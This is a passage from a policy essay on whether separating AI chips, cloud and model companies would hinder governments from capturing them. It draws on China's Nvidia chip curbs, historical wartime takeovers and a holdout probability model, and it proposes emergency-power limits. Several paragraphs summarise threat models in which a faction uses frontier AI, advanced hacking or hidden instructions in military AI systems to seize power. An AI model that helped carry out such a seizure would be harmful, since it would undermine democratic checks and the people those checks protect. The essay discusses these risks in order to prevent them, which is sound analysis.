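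Communist Party rules require a party organization in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law obliges employers to accommodate its activities. State-owned companies must discuss major decisions with their party committee first. In private companies, the committee has a weaker formal role, and its real influence probably depends on which executives belong to it.

Two laws could apply directly to an AI company. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to help with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and lawyers disagree about how much that phrase limits the duty. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition facilities and equipment, which would include data centers, once the legislature's standing committee has ordered a mobilization. China has not publicly ordered a mobilization for AI.

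China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the Pentagon lists Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as companies linked to China's military. The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in military work. The armed forces may not need the labs' help, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published the weights of many of their models for anyone to download.

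In practice, officials rely more on everyday powers. Companies must register public chatbots with the government, and many want state customers or access to state-funded computing. The Cairo Review calls the result "state steering" and argues that it leaves Beijing little reason to seize a lab. A regulator can also summon executives and tell them what it expects without issuing a formal order, as several regulators did when companies wanted to buy Nvidia's chips.

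### Whether companies may buy Nvidia's chips

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator acted under laws on data and network security. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that within two weeks of the summons, companies had received notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work.

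In September the regulator told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) and the Financial Times both attribute this to unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) notes that the Financial Times first described an order against all of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word "all". Engadget reports that the companies told their suppliers to stop work on the chip, so the order seems to have taken effect within days.

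The government set a separate rule for data centers built with state money. Two people told Reuters that new projects had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

The H200 was a harder decision than the H20 because it is about six times as powerful and better than Chinese chips for training models. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25%. China's main planning agency and its industry ministry then met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they needed and for what purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Officials considered requiring every buyer to purchase Chinese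 chips as well.

Chinese officials kept changing course on whether companies could buy Nvidia's H200 chip. In one week of January 2026, press reports moved from a temporary freeze, to an expected approval for commercial buyers, to permission only in special cases such as university research, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). Officials told companies to buy the chip only when "necessary" and did not define the word. They also told customs agents to keep it out, and one person briefed on the matter called this "basically a ban for now", according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*.

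In July the government partly relented. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the aim was to temporarily ease a shortage of training capacity. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but that most of the chips covered by each company's American license had to stay outside the mainland.

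Officials also wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors and save the H200s for training. They were now allocating foreign chips by deciding how many each company could import and what it should use them for, although no published order described this as allocation.

### What it cost the companies

In January Chinese companies had orders for more than two million Nvidia H200 chips at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion. By November several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese import approval, according to unnamed people in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

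The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the January price, those chips would be worth about $16 billion, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales of this chip family to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25. Nvidia may have sold the rest earlier or may still own them. It has since stopped shipping these chips to China and has not explained why.

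Companies that could not wait paid far more. By the end of October, a mainland seller was asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is more than $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces had cut power bills by up to half for large data centers running on domestic chips, after technology companies complained about the cost.

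It is hard to say how much of the shortage Beijing caused. Between December 2025 and May 2026, exporters asked Washington to license the sale of 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and it approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. US licensing would therefore have blocked about three-quarters of those chips even if Chinese officials had approved them all.

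The evidence on compliance has the same problem. Chinese chipmakers had 41% of the domestic market for AI accelerators by May 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. That share reflects both obedience to Beijing and the difficulty of buying foreign chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027 but is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, which Hindustan Times attributes to new American restrictions.

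### Shared computing and travel limits

The evidence for shared computing consists mostly of plans. The Cairo Review reports that China's current five-year plan refers to national monitoring and dispatch of computing power, and that officials are pushing large state-owned companies to invest in more computing power. In July 2025, Reuters reported that the industry ministry was working with the state telecom companies to link data centers into a network that could sell their spare capacity. None of this shows that a private lab such as DeepSeek has had to share its own machines with a rival.

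The evidence for travel limits is better, though much of it comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* adds that officials chose people for their importance to the country and that it was unclear how far the limits would spread. Previously, some engineers only had to report their trips.

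On September 15 the government announced restrictions that allow exit bans on national security grounds, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources said that spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to leave the country (summarized in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026)).

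The Chinese government can also put pressure on AI companies that have moved abroad. Manus, an AI company that started in China, had moved to Singapore by the time Meta bought it for $2 billion. Chinese officials demanded that Meta undo the purchase and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of the founders from leaving China during their investigation.

Travel limits would also make it harder for a seized lab's staff to leave for a foreign lab. But the limits may lead ambitious engineers to emigrate before they become important enough to need permission.

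### Where control is incomplete

DeepSeek is the clearest example of state direction that did not work. After its R1 model succeeded in early 2025, officials encouraged the lab to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the chips were not good enough for DeepSeek to complete a successful training run. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips instead and used Huawei's to run it.

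Other companies kept buying foreign technology where they could. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card in 2026, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Small numbers of H200s entered the mainland through intermediaries. Chinese labs also rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers until Washington tightened its rules in November. Moonshot then warned that losing this computing power could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. Beijing may have tolerated some of these purchases to keep its labs competitive, so they do not prove that the companies defied it.

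The companies have not united behind a national champion in chips either. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, Tencent may spend more on Enflame, and ByteDance is developing its own processors, although Tencent and ByteDance also buy from Huawei. Each is trying to avoid depending on a competitor. A government that wanted one shared supply of chips would have to overcome that rivalry.

Local governments compete too. Cities and provinces courted AI companies and built so many data centers that the network planned in 2025 was partly an attempt to use the surplus. According to the Reuters report, the centers were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity. The central government has to link centers that local officials built separately, which is difficult because they run on different makers' chips.

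Officials also have reasons to limit compulsion. They halted the share sale of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group in 2020 and fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion in 2021, but in 2025 they passed a law reaffirming the role of private companies. The Cairo Review argues that compulsion could drive away the engineers and slow the experimentation that made the labs useful. The July decision on H200s is consistent with this. Once the shortage threatened China's AI industry, officials let in foreign chips that they had kept out in January.

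### Whether a company can win in court

A Chinese company can sue a government agency under the Administrative Litigation Law, and companies sometimes win ordinary disputes over fines or permits. But a 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court excludes lawsuits over "administrative guidance", and much of the pressure over Nvidia's chips took roughly that form. The law also excludes lawsuits over acts of state involving defense or foreign affairs. A refused import license would be easier to challenge in theory, but the Communist Party leads the courts that would hear the case. In 2017 the head of the Supreme People's Court publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

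No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have sued over the chip instructions. The companies may have accepted the policy, or they may have stayed quiet because they had no realistic chance of winning. In the United States, Anthropic has won one of its two cases against the government so far. A Chinese lab that objected could bargain with officials or look for computing power abroad, but it could not expect an independent judge to overturn the instructions. Alibaba and ByteDance got permission to buy H200s because officials changed the policy, and officials could withdraw that permission by changing it again.

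## Whether a divided industry is easier for a state to capture

Chinese officials gave much the same instructions to Alibaba, which spans the AI stack, and to DeepSeek, which only develops models. If ownership mattered that little everywhere, breaking up AI companies would not restrain a government. Many supporters of antitrust law think ownership matters a great deal, because a government can easily capture a few giant companies. Others worry that small companies can't resist a state. Which view is right depends mostly on what the government wants and whether a law supports its demands.

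### The case against giants

The law professor Tim Wu makes the best-known case against giant companies in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). His American example is the 1912 election, when Theodore Roosevelt proposed to keep the remaining monopolies and put them under federal supervision. Wu thinks this would have left all commerce to a few monopolists "controlled by government (or perhaps vice versa)". Woodrow Wilson and William Howard Taft, who both preferred competition, together won about 65% of the vote.

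Wu also points out that companies coordinate on prices more easily when there are few of them. A ruler who wants their cooperation benefits in the same way, because he needs fewer agreements and fewer people learn about them.

The telephone industry is the usual evidence. The government broke up AT&T in the 1980s, but regulators later let many of the pieces merge. By 2011, four large mergers in ten years had left AT&T and Verizon close to a duopoly, which helped the spy agencies by giving them fewer companies to deal with, according to Roll Call's *Telecommunications* (2011). In an earlier book, Wu argued that the mergers probably helped the Bush administration keep its wiretapping secret for so long, according to a review quoted by New America (2010). That is plausible but hard to prove, and Roll Call found that even critics of the mergers hesitated to link their approval to the companies'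 help with surveillance. The American Prospect's review of the same book, *The Manichean World of Tim Wu* (2011), rejects his broader claim that the structure of an information industry determines how freely people can speak in it.

Large companies can also do things for a state that small ones can't. When the Pentagon planned a single cloud for the battlefield, it found only two eligible bidders, Amazon and Microsoft, which the Carnegie Endowment (2019) attributes to the vast cost of secure data centers around the world. Carnegie was warning against breaking up large companies, but a faction would value that capacity too. A large company may also be useful to more than one government. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that American technology companies working in China are likely to pass on technical advances to the Chinese state.

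Concentration might create public demand for a takeover. Senator Estes Kefauver argued in 1950 that once monopolies gain too much power, the public takes control through its government, which leads to either fascism or nationalization. Tim Wu's newer book, described in Columbia Law School's *The Age of Extraction With Tim Wu*, connects today's technology platforms to a rise in autocracy. Washington Monthly's *Resurrecting the Rebel Alliance* (2025) describes the danger as already present, with President Trump using the power of a new class of oligarchs.

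Critics dispute Wu's history, for example in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Tim Wu's Bad History*. Wu quotes an American secretary of war who concluded that German monopolies "brought Hitler to power", but Crane found that big business mostly did not support Hitler until he was chancellor. Wu's warning could still be right about what happened after that. Hitler's government obtained IG Farben's fuel process through a single contract, although it also took over Junkers, which had several competitors.

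### Small companies that can't fight back

Resisting a government has fixed costs, which take up a smaller share of a large company's revenue. The fine that the government sought from Yahoo in 2008 would have reached $26 million in four weeks. That is 26% of annual revenue for a company with $100 million in sales, but less than 0.01% for Alphabet. Judges are supposed to consider a company's means when they set such fines, but legal fees aren't adjusted this way. Anthropic could afford to fight the Pentagon in two courts at once partly because its commercial revenue was growing fast.

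A government can also set divided companies against each other, as the Army did with the telegraph companies, or turn to a competitor, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused. Separation also makes a lab that rents its computing power more vulnerable, because the government can pressure its suppliers too. Alphabet, which has its own chips and data centers, would be much harder to cut off from computing power.

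Retaliation is difficult to prove, and a smaller company may go out of business before it can try. The judge at the trial of Qwest's former chief executive would not let him tell the jury about the NSA's alleged retaliation, according to defense filings quoted in emptywheel's *Groundbreaker and the Secret Request*.

But small companies are sometimes more stubborn than large ones. *The connection between NSA wiretapping and telephone industry concentration*, a page on a personal website, observes that a few internet providers challenged illegal wiretaps even though secrecy rules make refusal hard for any company. In August 2013 Ladar Levison shut down Lavabit, his small encrypted email service, after a court ordered him to hand over the keys that protected his customers' traffic. The government got the keys but no longer had a service to monitor. The directors of a large public company would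 find it almost impossible to close the business over a principle, and they usually also have licenses, mergers and contracts to consider.

Political influence doesn't always help a giant company resist capture by the state. Wu told Keen On America that the most powerful companies could be expected to try to control the government rather than avoid it. Such a company might use its influence to get a good position in a state-linked coalition.

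The worry about weak companies also applies less to structural separation than to breakups in general, because the proposed laws would divide companies by layer and the pieces would still be huge. Google Cloud and the Gemini business could each pay for all the lawyers they needed. A start-up lab or a small cloud company would be in much more danger, but such companies are already small.

### When the law compels everyone

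A statute can let a government take over many companies almost as easily as one. On July 31, 1918, the American government took over the telephone system for a year, including both AT&T and its independent rivals, under a resolution Congress had passed about two weeks earlier. Janson and Yoo argue in *The Wires Go to War* that AT&T's later return to dominance owed much to the postmaster general, who ran the system, and that natural monopoly alone doesn't explain it. If so, the industry's concentration was partly a result of state control rather than a cause of it.

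However, an order that binds every company gives every company a reason to challenge it. In 1933 Congress let American industries write their own codes of competition, exempted the codes from antitrust law, and let the president make them binding. The system covered hundreds of industries before it ended in 1935, when the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry business in Brooklyn and faced jail for breaking their industry's code. A divided industry has more potential plaintiffs, and one successful challenge can end the order for every company, but only if the order is unlawful and the courts are independent.

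### A simple model of holdouts

Suppose a government needs one willing company in each of the three layers, and each company independently refuses with probability *h*. The government fails if every company in at least one layer refuses. With *n* companies in each of *k* separately owned layers, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − *h*^*n*)^*k*. For integrated companies, *k* is 1 because one willing company supplies all three layers.

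If each of three layers has four companies and *h* is 0.5, all four companies in a given layer refuse with probability 0.5⁴, or 0.0625. The government therefore finds a willing company in that layer with probability 0.9375. It finds one in all three layers with probability 0.9375³, or 0.824, and so fails with probability 0.176.

The table gives the probability that the government fails. The last two columns are for a government that needs every company in the industry, not just one per layer.

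| Industry | One per layer, *h* = 0.5 | One per layer, *h* = 0.1 | Every company, *h* = 0.5 | Every company, *h* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated company | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| One company in each of three layers | 0.875 | 0.271 | 0.875 | 0.271 |
| Four integrated companies | 0.0625 | 0.0001 | 0.9375 | 0.344 |
| Four companies in each of three layers | 0.176 | 0.0003 | 0.9998 | 0.718 |

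If the government needs only one company per layer, separating the layers makes the government easier to block, while competition within a layer makes it harder to block. Splitting four integrated companies by layer raises the chance of blocking the government from 0.0625 to 0.176. The government still usually succeeds, because it can ask four companies in each layer. In the real industry, some layers have fewer companies than others, and the layer with the fewest matters most. With one chipmaker, three cloud companies and five labs, the government would fail with probability 0.58, nearly all of it because the chipmaker might refuse.

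Lowering *h* to 0.1 is a rough way to represent compulsion. An industry with four companies per layer then stops the government only about three times in 10,000. On these numbers, compulsion makes structure nearly irrelevant in any industry with several competitors in each layer.

The model can also represent the worry that separate companies are weaker. Suppose an integrated giant holds out half the time. Three separate companies, one in each layer, would do worse than the giant if each held out less than about 21% of the time. With four companies per layer, the threshold rises to about 38%. Separation could therefore backfire in a competitive industry even if it made each company only somewhat less likely to hold out.

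### One stack or all of them

A government that wants a model for its own use needs to assemble only one stack. A faction trying to make itself permanent may also need to prevent anyone else from having comparable AI. Opponents could use an independent model to find the faction's surveillance tools or defend their own networks, and an independent lab's experts could explain to the public what the faction was doing. Having more companies makes this kind of control harder. If each of 12 companies has only a 0.1 chance of holding out (*h*), the probability that at least one does is 0.718.

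In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, the economists Besley and Prat (2005) modeled a similar problem in the press: how a government captures news outlets without censoring them. A government that wants to hide bad news has to silence every outlet, because any one of them could reveal it. An outlet that did so would also attract readers disappointed by the silenced ones, so each outlet can demand a high price for its silence, and the total the government must pay rises with the number of outlets.

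*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, applies related reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparing one project with several. It predicts that every project will work closely with the American government, but that fewer projects would mean closer integration with each, because officials have limited time and "there's only one President". Several projects would also leave more outsiders with the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. A single project could include checks and market mechanisms, but the paper argues that these would be less robust than having several projects, because a policy is easier to reverse than competition that companies depend on to survive.

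On the other hand, several projects might race each other and neglect safety, and a single project might be easier to protect from spies. Forethought calls the overall answer very unclear, but guesses that centralizing would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a project shared between governments, but Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue most of that work.

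Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a small group could use AI that surpasses top human experts to seize power. It argues that the risk is significantly higher if only one project develops frontier AI, but still serious if several do. A main concern is that a few executives or officials could get exclusive access to abilities such as advanced hacking. If many groups had the same abilities, they could keep each other in check.

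But a faction might not have to control every company to escape those checks. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Labs also use new models internally for months before releasing them, as Forethought notes, so a faction that captured the leading lab might act before other labs caught up. The spread of AI abilities would also give a faction more potential partners. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as rival labs and open models match Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, a smaller coalition could cause serious political disruption.

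Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, so that no single company's leaders can control the armed forces through hidden instructions in their systems. But this can also increase the danger from the government itself, because a government with several providers can replace any lab that refuses an unlawful request. Which effect matters more depends on whether a plot is more likely to come from a company or from the government.

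### Cutting off rivals

A government can also eliminate rival AI without making every company work for it. Rival AI needs chips, computing and a model, so controlling every company in any one of those layers would eventually be enough. When *h* is 0.5, four integrated companies, each with its own chips and data centers, would stop such a plan with probability 0.9375. If a law split them into 12 companies, four in each layer, the government would need to control only the four in any one layer, and the probability of stopping it would fall to 0.824.

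Compulsion makes the difference much larger. When *h* is 0.1, the four integrated companies stop the government with probability 0.344, and the 12 separate ones with probability 0.041. This may be the most serious argument against separation as a defense against the state, because separation would make it harder to assemble one stack but easier to shut down all the others. Hegseth's order to military contractors and allocation under the Defense Production Act both use this kind of dependence between layers.

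Cutting off a lab's rented computing would work immediately, while cutting off new chips would take much longer to have an effect. A separation law could reduce the danger of a cutoff by giving labs strong rights to continued service, or by letting them own data centers for their own use, as Ramzanali's exemption does. But the law would separate the industry less as labs became more self-sufficient.

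### Why the companies' decisions are connected

The model's weakest assumption is that each company decides independently. Companies hear the same news, consult the same few law firms and face the same courts. Suppose each company holds out with probability 0.1 against the half of a government's demands that look lawful, and with probability 0.9 against the half that look outrageous. The average is still 0.5, but four integrated companies now block the government with probability 0.33 instead of 0.0625, and four companies in each of three layers block it with probability 0.48 instead of 0.176.

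With four companies in each of three layers, the government succeeds with almost every lawful demand, but the companies block 96% of the outrageous ones. A single integrated company blocks 10% of the lawful demands and 90% of the outrageous ones. An industry that is both separated and competitive is therefore better at distinguishing a real emergency from an abuse of power.

That result depends on companies being able to tell the two apart. The telegraph companies didn't know that the NSA was using their messages to watch American activists, and a company can know just as little about a classified AI system. A probability of 0.9 is also very optimistic, since DuPont and the telegraph companies had doubts but asked for legal protection and then cooperated.

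One company's answer also affects the next company's. Once one agrees, another that refuses is more isolated, as happened with ITT. A refusal can encourage others to refuse, but it also leaves a contract for a competitor to win. The government can ask the most willing company first and use its agreement to persuade the rest. This makes one stack easier to assemble than the model suggests.

### The cases compared

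The table applies the four questions from the opening section to the main cases. Cases marked "few giants" support the view that large companies are easier to capture, and those marked "divided companies" support the view that smaller or competing ones are. In cases marked "compulsion", the government's legal power, or its freedom from independent courts, mattered more than the industry's structure.

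| Case | Legal power | Could companies refuse? | Time to integrate | What ended it | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Contracts | Legally, yes | 7 weeks to sign DuPont | Laws of 1954 and 1964, in part | Few giants |
| War Production Board | War Powers Acts | Rarely in practice | About 5 months to convert factories | End of the war | Compulsion |
| Railroads, 1917 | Statute of 1916 | No | 2 days | Congress, after 26 months | Compulsion |
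| Telephones, 1918 | Resolution of Congress | No | About 2 weeks | Return to owners after a year | Compulsion |
| Steel mills, 1952 | None the Court accepted | Yes, by suing | Hours | Supreme Court, after 55 days | None of them |
| Junkers, 1933 | Criminal investigations | Not for long | Under a year | Germany's defeat | Divided companies |
| IG Farben, 1933 | Price guarantee | Yes, at a cost | Under a year | Germany's defeat | Few giants |
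| German steel, 1937 | Threat of sabotage charges | Briefly | 5 months | Germany's defeat | Divided companies |
| SHAMROCK | Informal assurances | Yes | About 7 weeks | Senate inquiry, 1975 | Both structural views |
| Section 702 | Secret directives | Only by going to court | 6 months for Yahoo, under an earlier law | Not over; approval runs to March 2027 | Compulsion |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Supply-chain designations | Yes | Hours to sign OpenAI, months to replace Claude | Still in court | Divided companies |
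| Intel and Nvidia, 2025–26 | Grants and persuasion | Formally, yes | 2 weeks and 5 days | Not over | Few giants |
| China's chip instructions | Notices and meetings | Not openly | Days to weeks | Officials' own changes of mind | Compulsion |

Some of these labels are debatable. DuPont was only one of many contractors, but Groves had very few people there to convince. SHAMROCK supports both structural views because the Army had only three companies to approach and could still play one off against another. The steel mill case supports none of the three views because the industry's structure made little difference and the courts rejected the power the government claimed.

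Compulsion explains five cases, more than any other factor, but in four of them the government had a statute to rely on, and in the fifth, China, companies had no independent court to turn to. Where American officials had no clear law, they had to persuade a company, so it mattered how many they could ask and how much each had to lose. The cases are not a fair sample, because historians and reporters notice governments that got their way or fought in public, while a company that quietly refused and heard nothing more would leave little trace.

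Almost all the governments in the table wanted production, data or influence, and did not need to control every possible rival. Nazi Germany came closest to wanting such complete control, and it left most companies in private hands because they were useful and no court or opposition party could protect them. The table is therefore much better evidence about assembling one stack than about controlling all of them. Having more companies should hinder a government most when it tries to control every stack.

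## Laws that could stop emergency powers from undoing separation

A government can combine separately owned AI companies without buying any of them, so a separation law meant to restrain the government must also limit emergency powers. The proposals so far don't do this, and Ramzanali's sample bill expressly leaves other laws in force.

A separation law with no clause on emergencies would probably have the same effect as Ramzanali's clause. Courts rarely find that a new statute has repealed an older one by implication if people can obey both, as companies could here. A cloud company can stay out of the model business, as a separation law requires, and still hand its machines to a lab under an allocation order. The antitrust defense for voluntary agreements could survive too.

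### Naming the powers in the statute

Congress has had to close a similar gap before. The 1978 surveillance law, FISA, made its procedures the exclusive means of intelligence wiretapping inside the United States. The Bush administration later argued that Congress had created an exception in 2001 by authorizing force against al-Qaeda. In 2008 Congress added that only an express authorization in a statute could do that. A separation law could borrow the technique:

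> (a) The President may not use a covered power to place AI chips, computing or models belonging to separately owned companies under common direction for more than 60 days, unless Congress approves the order in a law that refers to this section.
>
> (b) The same limit applies to an order that takes away computing a model developer has contracted to use.
>
> (c) "Covered power" means any power under the Defense Production Act of 1950; section 3816 of title 50 or section 4882 of title 10, United States Code; section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act; or any other law that depends on war, emergency or national defense.
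>
> (d) "Common direction" means deciding what companies in two or more layers produce, compute or supply for a common purpose, through one order or several.
>
> (e) An order that Congress has not approved under (a) has no force after 60 days. For one year afterward, the President may not issue a substantially similar order without that approval.
>
> (f) No defense under the Defense Production Act covers conduct that this section forbids.
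>
> (g) A later law creates an exception only if it refers to this section.

Clause (b) is included because separation makes it easier to cut off a lab's rented computing. Clause (g) can't bind a later Congress, which could repeal the whole section, but it would stop a president from finding an exception in a vague law about something else. A president who ignored an express ban would also fall into the weakest of Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power from the steel case.

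Most of the arguments would be about definitions. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to fight without approval from Congress. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past that limit, arguing that the campaign didn't amount to "hostilities". A president could similarly say that orders to three companies each had a different purpose. The wording above also covers only legal powers, so it would not apply to ordinary contracts or a president's call to Nvidia's directors.

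### Six safeguards

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Who enforces it | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Control that outlasts the emergency | Companies, which can stop complying | Routine extensions |
| Ban on exclusive access | A government monopoly on a model or a layer | Auditors, competitors | Government-owned machines |
| Limits on information sharing | Permanent pooling of weights and methods | Antitrust plaintiffs | Passing information through an agency |
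| Notice of classified orders | Programs known only to the executive | Congressional committees | Telling few members, or telling them late |
| Fast court review | Orders without a legal basis | Federal judges | Acting before the ruling |
| Protection for refusal | Punishment for turning down an unlawful order | Courts, inspectors general | Unexplained loss of contracts or licenses |

### Why emergencies need an end date

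The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency and requires him to name the powers he is using. It originally let the two houses of Congress end the emergency by a resolution that did not need his signature.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a similar device in immigration law, which the House had used to order the deportation of a former student. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the emergencies act in 1985 to comply, so a president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency he declared.

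President Trump vetoed two resolutions in 2019 to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. He had declared it that February to pay for a wall, after Congress gave him less money than he wanted. The first resolution passed the House 245–182 and the Senate 59–41, and the House failed to override his veto. Both houses passed the second in September. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021.

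If national emergencies expired automatically unless Congress renewed them, the 2019 votes in Congress against the border emergency would have ended it. A president can currently keep an emergency in force with the support of just over a third of either house, but under an expiry rule he would need a majority in both. An expiry rule is consistent with *Chadha* because the power ends under a law that a president has already signed.

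Expiry would also be harder to sabotage. In March 2025 the House prevented a guaranteed vote on resolutions against certain tariff emergencies by adopting a rule that the rest of that year's session did not count as calendar days for those resolutions. If an emergency power expired unless Congress renewed it, blocking the vote would end it.

Extensions become routine, which weakens this safeguard. Congress most recently extended the Defense Production Act in one sentence of a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026). The law passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Approving an order should therefore require a separate vote on that order.

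### What courts can do in time

Courts sometimes read emergency laws narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of property during a declared emergency, and Trump had used it to tax imports from most of the world. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that those words "cannot bear such weight", according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). He noted that the act never mentions tariffs and that no earlier president had read it as allowing them. Five other justices, liberal and conservative, joined the holding (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

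A frontier lab could make the same argument about the Defense Production Act, which doesn't mention retraining a model. The ruling helps a cloud company less, because the act mentions allocating facilities. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* also stresses that the case concerned taxation, a power the Constitution gives to Congress.

The Supreme Court said it had "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (quoted in Padfield, 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling*). Judges are therefore more likely to decide what a statute permits than whether an emergency is real. A separation law would be easier to enforce if it depended on facts a judge can check, such as a date or a percentage of capacity.

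The tariff case was also slow. The timeline in HULR's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* runs 267 days, from a first injunction on May 29, 2025, to the final ruling on February 20, 2026. Lower courts had put their own rulings on hold, so the government kept collecting the tariffs. Unlike that money, a secret can't be returned once other companies have learned it. On the day he lost, Trump turned to another trade law, which allows a tariff of up to 15% for 150 days unless Congress extends it. If a separation law named only one emergency power, a president could likewise turn to another.

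Congress could require a court ruling, perhaps within seven days, before an order to copy model weights or give training methods to a competitor takes effect, because such an order is very hard to reverse. An order to lend out data centers for a month wouldn't need a ruling first. The company can take them back, so it could comply immediately and sue afterward.

### Exclusive access and shared secrets

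A ban on exclusive access would work better as a numerical limit, because a contract could avoid being "exclusive" by leaving other customers a token share. Congress might forbid the government to use more than a quarter of any company's accelerators without congressional approval. The ban should also allow the special versions of models that labs already make for the military.

The government could avoid any such limit by owning its machines. The administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That would buy about 1.5 million processors at Dodge's price of $30,000 each, if none of it went to buildings or power.

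Voluntary agreements need limits on what companies may tell each other. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes the presidential finding behind the munitions agreement of June 2026, a single sentence that repeated the statute's test. An AI agreement could let companies share spare capacity and warnings about attacks, but not weights, training methods or customers' data. Private plaintiffs would be the best enforcers because the attorney general answers to the president. The limits would also have to cover information that an agency gets from one company and passes to another company, which is roughly how the Army linked the Manhattan Project's contractors.

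### Secret orders and refusals

Telling Congress about a secret order doesn't stop it. The Bush administration told a few congressional leaders about its warrantless surveillance. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in 2003 that he couldn't evaluate the program because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff or outside experts, but he could do little more than send the letter and keep a sealed copy.

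Requiring officials to notify Congress of an order would work better if the order had no legal force until they did. Officials would send the full text of the order to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees, who could have help from staff with security clearances, and the company would get a receipt. Without a receipt, the company could safely refuse to comply. The receipt would have to be automatic, because a committee chair who could withhold it would have the kind of legislative veto that the Supreme Court rejected in *INS v. Chadha*.

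The Defense Production Act currently makes it safer for a company to obey a doubtful order than to refuse it. Congress could suspend the penalties for a company that challenges an irreversible order within a few days. Federal employees already have some protection if they refuse an order that would require them to break the law, and Congress could give the same protection to staff at AI labs and cloud companies.

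These protections work best against open punishment. Officials can quietly decline to renew a contract, and courts have been reluctant to second-guess decisions about security clearances. A law could presume retaliation if a company lost a contract or license within a year of refusing, so that officials would have to give their reasons. It would still be hard to prove that a president had made a threatening phone call.

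### Bills before Congress in December 2026

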